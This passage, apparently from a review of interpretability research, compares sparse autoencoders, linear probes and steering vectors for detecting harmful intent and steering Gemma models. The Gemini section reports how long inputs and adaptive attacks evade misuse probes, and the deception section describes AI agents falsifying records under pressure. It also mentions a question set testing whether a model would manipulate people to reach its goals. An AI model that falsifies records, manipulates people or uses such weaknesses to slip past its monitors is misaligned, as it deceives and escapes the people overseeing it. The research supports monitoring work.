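The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The SAE probes did worse. Even the best single latent could not fit the training set. The team then trained linear classifiers on only k selected latents, for k between 2 and 50. Classifiers with five or more latents came close to the dense probe, and those with about 20 were nearly perfect on new examples from the training sources. But out of distribution, these classifiers did distinctly worse than the dense probe, the opposite of what the team had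 predicted.

The SAEs may have underperformed because they lacked latents for things that occur mostly in chats. They came from a public release, Gemma Scope, which was trained on ordinary text rather than conversations with the model. The team therefore finetuned them on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well as finetuning, and adding the probe's training prompts to the data made no significant difference.

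The team also trained a linear probe on ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. This probe can use every latent at once, so any drop in performance must come from what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The table shows the drop in AUROC compared with a probe on the original activation.

| SAE | Training data | Test data from the same sources | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
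| Finetuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

An AUROC of 0.999 means the probe ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in about 1 of 1,000 random pairs. Lowering the AUROC by 0.048 raises this to about 49 in 1,000.

The toy SAE lost a linearly readable property in the same way. Its reconstruction kept only French, so the reading for question dropped from 0.10 to 0. In the DeepMind experiment, the lost information hardly mattered on familiar data, presumably because other properties of the harmful texts could substitute for it, though less reliably on new data.

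### Why the SAE probes did worse

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is correct. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the concepts that the model uses. In that case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. To illustrate, suppose a text's harmfulness is the sum of 100 independent features with equal variance. If a dense probe can read each feature, it can read their sum with a single dot product, because a sum of linear readings is also linear. A score based on only k of the features has a correlation of

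√(k/100)

with the full sum, which is 0.45 for k = 20.

That calculation alone can't explain why about 20 latents were almost enough on familiar data. But features are rarely independent. If most of the harmful training texts have most of the 100 features, and the harmless ones have few, almost any 20 will separate them. A new dataset where the features occur in different combinations would show how much the probe left out.

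The SAE's dictionary may also be at fault. The model may use a few simple concepts that the SAE has distorted or missed, and the loss from reconstruction suggests that the SAE discarded something relevant. The dictionary could also represent accidental differences between the datasets just as well as real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not make it more likely to rely on the real ones.

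If the problem is a bad dictionary, better training could fix it, and experiments that compare trained SAEs with random baselines bear on that possibility. If the model has no compact concept of harmful intent, a better-trained SAE would describe the model more accurately but still give a safety team no convenient latent to monitor. Smith and colleagues consider the shortfall a problem for SAEs either way, since detecting harmful intent is one of the things people want from them. They also say they are less sure than before that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution.

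SAEs did help the team clean the training data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two training datasets seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only Alpaca contained questions, while the HarmBench examples were all instructions. They cleaned up differences of this kind before the main test. A probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned to detect question marks, so the dense probe's score of 0.999 depends partly on a cleanup that an SAE prompted.

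The team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs for now. This experiment alone would not have led them to do so, but other groups had also reported poor results when using SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from models and, in the AxBench comparison, to steer them. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but they did not call SAEs useless and kept them as a tool.

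### A wider comparison on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit dense probes, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, each with two possible answers. One task was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and another was to tell whether a tweet was happy. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

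Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the activations, including a small neural network and logistic regression, the dense linear probe described earlier.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods using what they called a "quiver of arrows". A practitioner picks whichever available method scores best on validation data, then measures it on separate test data. They did this with the five ordinary methods alone and again with SAE probes added. The change in the test score is what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available, and it can be negative. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and logistic regression scores 0.90, so the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.88 on test data and logistic regression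 scores 0.90, having the extra option lowered the test score by 0.02.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit there. They hoped that SAEs would help when data was poor, because a small set of meaningful latents might steer the classifier towards the right pattern. They tested four such regimes:

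- Data scarcity, with as few as 2 training examples and at most 1,024.
- Class imbalance, in which one answer made up between 5% and 95% of the examples.
- Label noise, in which they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- Covariate shift, in which the test texts differed systematically from the training texts.

SAE probes did not improve average performance when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, although the quiver method picked them for up to 40 datasets. That method doesn't work with noisy labels, because the validation labels are noisy too, so Kantamneni and colleagues instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again did no better.

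The researchers tested covariate shift on eight datasets, with changes such as translating the text into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generalised better overall. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English test sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. Its automatically generated label, "mentions of living rooms", did not reflect this difference between languages.

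Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. They had another language model rank eight latents by relevance, then removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on two of the shifted datasets by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it, so the relevant latents had failed to generalise.

They also found that less sparse SAEs, which allow more latents to be active at once, gave better probes, while dictionary size made little difference. Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, but across eight designs published between 2023 and 2024, probing performance improved only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

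Earlier research at Anthropic had found that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. That research took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they also took the maximum, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%. But the comparison was unfair because the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%.

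### What the comparisons show about linearity

The dense probe's success shows that harmful intent was linearly readable at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes did worse on the same activations, so they must have lacked something SAEs need besides linear structure, such as sparse features or a dictionary that contains the concept in a usable form.

This is evidence against treating the two methods as one bet, because the shared premise held and only one of them succeeded.

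The experiment lowers the estimate of an SAE programme's chances when a concept is linearly readable, but gives no information about either method's chances when it isn't. Dense probes and SAEs could still both fail on a concept that the model stores in a curved or scattered form. Finding out would require testing both methods on a concept known not to be linearly readable.

Kantamneni and colleagues' results support the same interpretation less directly, because some of their baselines were non-linear, and a non-linear method can succeed even when a property is not linearly readable. But logistic regression alone beat SAE probes on average in every regime, so the baselines' advantage did not depend on the non-linear methods.

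Detecting harmful intent with a linear probe is also a weaker result than finding a feature for it. Smith and colleagues note that the dense probe may combine a great many concepts, none of which is harmful intent.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

Defenders of SAEs can reply that all these tests used SAEs for the wrong kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs get negative results on tasks where a known concept is the input, such as detecting sycophancy or steering a model towards it, and positive results on tasks where an unknown concept is the output. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, and learn that surprise is one of them. The concept is unknown only in the sense that she didn't know beforehand that surprise predicted clicks.

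*Position* argues that SAEs should do worse at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. That is true of the reconstruction, but it doesn't settle whether a probe on the latents would also do worse. The latents are non-linear functions of the activation, so a linear classifier on them can compute things that a linear classifier on the activation can't. SAEs could therefore have won, and it took an experiment to show that they mostly didn't. *Position* also cites newer positive results for SAEs on known concepts, so the difference in how well they do on the two kinds of task may not be permanent.

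In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, one reader argued that even an SAE that represented every feature perfectly might do worse than a dense probe. The experiments used one layer for all tasks, and a concept that is compact in another layer might be spread over many features in that one. A dense probe can combine many weak clues in a way that an SAE probe with a limited number of latents cannot. The reply conceded that the results matter little to someone who only wants unsupervised discovery, but argued that SAEs are less useful in practice if they faithfully represent the model's own concepts and those aren't the concepts people care about.

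The debugging results fit the distinction between known and unknown concepts, since nobody at DeepMind had thought to look for question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar surprises with SAEs, then showed that ordinary methods could reveal them too. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one latent that separated the two groups was active mainly on full stops. AI texts usually ended with a full stop, and human ones more often with a space. When the researchers ran their logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Their post adds that using the SAE was considerably easier in practice, and that the probe method might miss a spurious pattern that was only the second or third most important.

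Another dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models label 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority label differed from the official one for a quarter of them. On these disputed sentences, one SAE latent matched the majority label far more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones. The latent is useful for finding suspicious labels, but it doesn't detect grammaticality better than logistic regression does.

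However, the weaknesses of SAEs in detection can also limit discovery. An auditor can find a concept only if the dictionary contains a latent for it, and the loss from reconstruction shows that a dictionary may leave out information about something as important as harmful intent. An auditor who trusted the living-room latent's label would also wrongly assume that the latent covered French. An SAE can still lead an auditor to a hidden problem, and some audits of models with planted objectives have tested whether it does.

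### DeepMind's later position and new SAEs

By the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had adopted much the same division of labour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they call SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but recommend that researchers with a specific question build a dataset and study it directly. They advise trying prompting, steering and probing before more elaborate methods. They regret spending so long improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. They learned more from the failed prediction about sparse probes. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presented the change as a move from reverse-engineering whole models towards work that researchers can test on today's models.

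The team also continued to release SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It cites a surge of work using such tools to study models' internal processes and trace circuits. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says fundamental research on SAEs is still a low priority. The release applies several lessons from the earlier experiments, for example by including versions finetuned for the chat models.

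Smith and colleagues also tried discouraging latents that are active on a large share of tokens, which people often find hard to interpret. Their original sparsity penalty depended only on how often latents were active on average, so two latents each active on 10% of tokens received the same penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. The squares add up to 0.02 for the first pair and 0.036 for the second, so training now favours the more even pair. Gemma Scope 2 also penalises frequent latents. This makes the dictionary easier to read, but it builds the sparsity assumption in more firmly. If a model has an important feature that is active on a fifth of all tokens, the penalty pushes the SAE more strongly towards breaking it up.

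### Probes in Gemini and the problem of long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against misuse in its Gemini models. They tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Screening every request with a second, equally capable language model might double the cost of running the system. Probes reuse activations that the model has already computed, and the best ones performed about as well as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

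The simplest linear probe, though, missed 99.13% of the test attacks in which a harmful request was inserted into a software project of more than 900,000 tokens. This probe computes a score w·h for each token and averages the scores over the whole input. If a request of 100 tokens scores 1 on each token and everything else scores 0, the average is 100/900,000, or about 0.0001, which no practical threshold would catch.

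An attention probe, which learns to give more weight to some tokens than to others, should be less affected by this. But even if each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the 100 harmful tokens still get only about 1% of the total weight. The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected avoids the dilution by computing a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and taking the highest, so a short harmful passage counts for as much in a long input as in a short one. But a long input also has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each of 900,000 tokens had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of triggering one, about 9% of harmless inputs of that length would be flagged.

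| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Known jailbreaks missed | New adaptive attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

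The two linear probes have the same form and training, and differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. Changing that step cut the misses on long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%, so the linear score did respond to the harmful passages. But it was not precise enough, as false alarms rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. Non-linearity alone didn't solve the problem either. The attention probe and the selected probe both pass each activation through a small non-linear network before scoring it, and the attention probe still missed most long attacks. The failures on long inputs came mainly from how the probes combined evidence across tokens, which is separate from how the model represents a concept at any one token.

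The selected probe was not purely linear. When a simple linear probe proved inadequate, the developers switched to a non-linear classifier, as any monitoring programme could, and kept the rest of their approach.

Training on long inputs also helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Another remedy was to use the probe for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either method alone, though Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide. None of their techniques substantially reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and the selected probe missed 42.46% of the adaptive attacks.

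The contrast with the AUROC of 0.999 in the harmful-intent test comes partly from harder data and partly from a stricter standard. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed monitor has to use one. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, a probe that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose thresholds.

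### Probes for deception

Detecting deception by the model itself is harder than monitoring requests, and deception is also harder to label than a request for malware. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, trained linear probes to detect deception and also tried probes on SAE latents. Smith and colleagues report that the linear probes did better, as they had for harmful intent. Kramár and colleagues cite Apollo's work as evidence that probes can reliably detect a model's deceptive intent.

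Later results also depend heavily on the threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on records of AI agents that worked under pressure with access to tools. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns triggered an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The AUROC can be high despite this low detection rate because it averages the share of neutral turns that each deceptive record outscores. A record that outscores 98% of neutral turns adds 0.98 to that average, but goes undetected when the threshold is set so that only the top 1% of neutral turns trigger an alarm.

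The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the researchers replayed the records to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification that another model could pick up from the record of the agent's actions. Deception that left no trace in the record would be harder to detect, and it is the case where safety researchers most want access to the agent's own activations.

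## Steering toward 500 concepts: a direction that detects may not steer

A model may not use everything that a probe can read from its activations, so adding a good probe's weights to those activations could have little effect on what it writes. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark that scores the same vector twice, once for detecting a concept and once for making the model write about it. The paper applies the benchmark to the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer.

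### How AxBench scores a vector

The concepts are short descriptions, such as "programming code contains syntactic errors", that language models had written for the latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each answer. The Gemma model supplied 72 negative examples by answering instructions normally. The test set also has harder negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For a concept about rivers, one could be a text that uses "bank" to mean a savings bank.

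The detection score is an AUROC. High scores are fairly easy to get, since a classifier that only counted the words in each text reached 0.914. A detector may also benefit from differences in style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones.

For the steering score, the researchers added the vector to the activations while the model answered ten instructions per concept. A language model then gave each answer a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

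3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which also runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if any rating is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later used the same scoring, which takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. In one example, they asked a model steered towards alcohol how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. It was rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. In another, they asked a model steered towards China for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and it recommended the sights of Beijing. It was rated 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings is 1. A perfect answer that never mentions the concept also scores 0.

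Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

### The same vectors on two tasks

Difference-in-means, the common way to get a steering vector, subtracts one average activation from another. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector to both detect and steer. They also tested prompting, which puts an instruction to include the concept before the user's request. The table averages over the four layers. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method steered better than the SAE, with ties counting as half.

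| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |

The probe, difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 detect concepts about equally well, with no statistically significant differences between them. But ReFT-r1 steers more than five times as well as the probe. The probe also steers worse than the SAE, though it detects concepts much better.

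The two SAE rows show that, even within one method, better detection may not mean better steering. The first row uses the latent whose label had supplied the concept. The second uses the latent that best separated positive from negative texts in the training examples. Choosing the latent this way raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly.

Steering also depends on the layer. From layer 20 to layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model, the detection AUROC of difference-in-means fell slightly, from 0.955 to 0.921, while its steering score halved, from 0.322 to 0.158.

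### Why a good detector can steer badly

Wu and colleagues scaled the probe and difference-in-means vectors to length 1 and added them to the activations in the same way, so the difference must come mostly from their directions. (The strengths also differed somewhat, because they depended on the highest detection score that each vector produced.)

Two good detectors can point in different directions. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and texts about a concept raise the first by 1 and the second by 3. Unrelated properties of the text also move the two numbers independently, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Difference-in-means gives the vector (1, 3). A classifier does better by relying more on the first number, which is less noisy. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a classifier, divides each difference by the variance, which gives (1/0.01, 3/1) = (100,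 3). If the variation follows a normal distribution, (1, 3) has an AUROC of 0.99 and (100, 3) has an AUROC of almost exactly 1.

Suppose the next layer makes the model write about the concept once the second number has risen by 2. Scaled to length 1, the difference-in-means vector is about (0.32, 0.95), so a strength of 2.1 is enough. The classifier's vector is about (1, 0.03), so it needs a strength of 67. That also raises the first number by 67, although the concept normally raises it by 1, so the model would probably produce nonsense.

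The AxBench scores fit this explanation but can't confirm it on their own. AxBench used the SAE's encoder direction to detect concepts and its decoder direction to steer, so the SAE's low steering score doesn't come from steering with the encoder direction.

ReFT-r1 avoids the problem by training a single direction, w, for both detection and steering. It scores each token as ReLU(h·w), where h is the token's activation. It then averages the k highest scores in the text, multiplies w by that average and adds the result to every activation. Training adjusts w so that the model, steered this way, gives a high probability to answers that contain the concept. A penalty on the scores outside the top k keeps w selective enough to work as a detector.

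Training a vector to steer doesn't guarantee that it will steer well. Another method in AxBench trained a vector only on the probability of the positive answers, and its steering score was 0.026, the lowest of all the methods. This is possibly because the vector learned its own length during training, and the benchmark then multiplied it by an additional steering strength.

ReFT-r1 gets its result by adding a single direction to the activations, so the probe's poor steering score doesn't mean that no linear intervention works for these concepts. Mostly, the probe had found the wrong direction for steering. A developer with an accurate probe has some reason to expect that a steering vector exists, but she would still have to find and test it.

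However, we can't infer from the averages how strongly probing and steering scores are correlated. Steering could score far lower than probing on average and still do worst on the same concepts where probing does worst. Measuring the correlation requires comparing the two scores for each concept.

On the larger model, simply prompting for a concept scored about 1.07 at both layers, while steering with ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401. Jørgensen and Hansen consider this comparison somewhat unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues note that jailbreaks can circumvent prompting, which is one reason to want an alternative. But AxBench did not test steering under attack, and with every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

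### Latents that respond to a word and latents that produce it

Wu and colleagues warned that the SAE's low steering score is partly due to bad labels. Language models wrote each latent's label from texts that activated it, and these labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

Even an accurate label of this kind may not describe how a latent affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have an understandable effect on its output. One latent in layer 8 of the smaller Gemma model responds to the word "primary". When they steered strongly with it, the model repeated "school school school", as though continuing from "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair". When they steered with it at a suitable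 strength, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

To find output features, Arad and colleagues first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's output vectors, which gives a list of the 20 tokens it should promote. They then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified. For the highest-ranked token on the list, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

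(1 − r/V) · p.

The output score is how much this quantity increases over the unmodified model. Computing it requires only one run per latent and no labelled examples. Input features are common in the first half of the model and output features in the last third, and few latents are both.

They then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. In the table, LoRA is a low-compute finetuning method that AxBench used for comparison.

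| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The filtered SAE's score is about three times as high as in the original benchmark, but the filter accounts for only part of the gain. At layer 31, the score had already risen from 0.140 to 0.387 before any filtering, and this rise makes up three-quarters of the total improvement. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the language model's ratings may be unstable. Either way, it is risky to compare their SAE scores with the older scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA.

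The filter also changes which concepts the average covers. Each concept in the benchmark has one latent, so discarding a latent also discards its concept. The scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all the concepts. The higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a discarded concept.

Still, the filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20 in the same experiment, so choosing latents by their effect does seem to help. Earlier work at Google DeepMind suggested something similar. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda found that a single anger latent steered GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, better than the full vector they had extracted it from. For weddings, a steering vector made from the latents that looked relevant worked much worse than the original. Some of the latents that mattered had seemed to be about the word "constantly", which was in the prompt.

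### Labelling latents with tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen used topics tagged by people instead of the automatic labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well they could predict the tag from the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active. They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

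When they steered the larger Gemma model with these latents, the scores for several forums roughly matched AxBench's LoRA result. Random latents with their old automatic labels scored about what Wu and colleagues had reported. The output score contributed only modestly. The latents selected by the new procedure also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so some of the improvement came from selecting better latents. SAEs with many active latents worked about as well as very sparse ones, which fits the view that steering itself doesn't need sparse features.

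Prompting still did better, but SAE steering nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and think this makes it less useful in production.

Their comparison with AxBench has limits of its own:

- They used layers 17 and 32, whereas AxBench used 20 and 31.
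- They steered only towards topics for which the SAE had a well-matched latent. AxBench fixed its list of concepts in advance, although it took them from SAE labels.
- Their topics were simpler, and prompting improved on them too.
- They took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new topics.

They also present choosing a separate strength for each latent as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen a separate strength for each concept there. The procedure did transfer to layer 17, which was not used for tuning, but it did not steer Meta's Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs.

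The rebuttal therefore shows that AxBench underestimated what some SAE latents can do. It doesn't show that an SAE is the best way to get a steering vector. SAEs were supposed to have the advantage of needing no labels, but choosing a latent this way requires tagged posts, and the same posts could be used to compute a difference-in-means vector or train ReFT-r1. Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare these methods on the same topics.

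### Behaviours that resist steering

AxBench mostly tests whether a model mentions a topic. Safety researchers are more interested in changing how a model behaves, and a steering vector's effect on behavior varies from one question to the next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies this in Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. One set tests whether the model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later, and another tests whether it would manipulate people to reach its goals.

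Braun ran each question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour appended and once with the answer that doesn't, and subtracted the second activation from the first. The steering vector was the average of 250 such differences. Braun then added this vector to the model's activations while it answered new questions, and measured how much its preference for the target answer changed. The preference rose on average but fell for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

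Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, which makes the steering vector shorter than a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the easiest behaviours to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 1/2 and less than 1/4.

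The other measurement is how well the two kinds of activation separate when projected onto the steering direction. Braun divides the distance between their means by their typical spread,

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋)).

Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer reversals.

This provides some of the behaviour-by-behaviour evidence that the AxBench averages lack. A direction with a higher d′ is also a better detector, so detection and steering tend to succeed on the same behaviours, at least when both use the difference-in-means direction. The outcomes of probing and steering programmes are therefore probably positively correlated, though success in one doesn't guarantee success in the other.

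### Non-linearity or the wrong direction

Braun concludes that steering fails when the model represents a behaviour non-linearly, so that no single direction describes it well. If so, the failures would count against the premise, shared by steering and linear probes, that a single direction can represent a behaviour. But steering could also fail when the representation is linear, if the steering vector were a poor estimate of the right direction.

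Too little data is an unlikely cause. For most behaviours, a vector computed from 150 differences had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. This slightly overstates the stability, because the 150 were drawn from the same 500, but Braun used more than 150 in the main experiments (250).

Low directional agreement is weaker evidence of non-linearity than it appears. Suppose every difference is the sum of the correct steering vector v and some unrelated variation that is perpendicular to v and averages to zero. If the unrelated part is √15 times as long as v, each difference is four times as long as v and has a cosine of 0.25 with it. Yet the average over many questions is close to v, and adding v would work on every question. Disagreement between the differences therefore doesn't explain the failures by itself.

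One possible explanation is that the average settles on a stable but wrong direction. The paired activations differ in their answer token, "A" or "B", so the difference between them may partly capture how the model processes answers. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with instructions or worked examples, and the resulting vectors differed greatly, with pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The two least similar vectors are 86 degrees apart, so if one correct direction exists, at least one of them is 43 degrees or more away from it. Braun points out that the activation was recorded before the answer for some prompts and at the answer for others, which would explain part of the difference.

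None of the seven prompts was clearly better than the others, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one were usually hard with all. Braun takes this as a sign that the difficulty comes from how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but all seven vectors were averages of differences, so a weakness in that method could also explain the result.

Braun also fitted linear classifiers to the activations, and these separated the two answers with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This doesn't show that the behaviours were linearly readable, because Braun fitted and displayed the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Checking whether the separation was real would require testing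 the classifiers on new activations.

Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. A more direct test would train a single vector to steer the resistant behaviours, as ReFT-r1 does for topics. If the trained vector worked, the averaging method would be at fault, and linear steering could continue with better vectors. If it failed and an intervention that varied with the activation succeeded, the case for non-linearity would be much stronger.

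## Testing sparse autoencoders against random baselines

SAEs did worse than dense probes at detecting harmful intent and worse than prompting at steering. This may be because the model's features aren't sparse or linear, because the SAEs learned the wrong dictionary even though sparse, linear features exist, or because the tests underrate SAEs.

Only a lack of linear structure would also threaten probes and steering. If the tests were bad, the negative results would be less worrying, but any positive results from the same tests would also be weaker evidence.

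### Artificial data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) rule out the first explanation by generating their own activations. Each activation has 100 dimensions and is a weighted sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200 random directions, so the features are linear and sparse by construction. Each SAE has 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the generated data.

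The team measured reconstruction by explained variance,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. This is 0 for an SAE that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect one. To measure recovery, they took each true feature and found the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with it.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as recovered if a latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered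 7 to 9%.

A sparse autoencoder can fail even when every feature is linear and sparse, so its failure on a real model is weak evidence that the model lacks such features.

The test may be harsher than a real model, though, because it fits 20 active features into only 100 dimensions. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed scales with k log(m/k), which is about 102 here. Even non-linear decoding may therefore be near its limit, although the unknown constants make this uncertain. However, the artificial features were independent, and correlations could make the task harder. TopK again did best on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated. With 20 active latents, its average best cosine was 0.64, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs.

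### How a dictionary can reconstruct well and miss the features

Common features contribute most to reconstruction. In the second experiment, the rarest features were active about once in 316,000 samples and the commonest about once in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The commonest 9% of features therefore account for

1 − 10^(−4.3 × 0.09) ≈ 59%

of all feature activity. An SAE that learns only those has already captured most of what the loss rewards, and it can approximate some of the rest with latents that match no feature.

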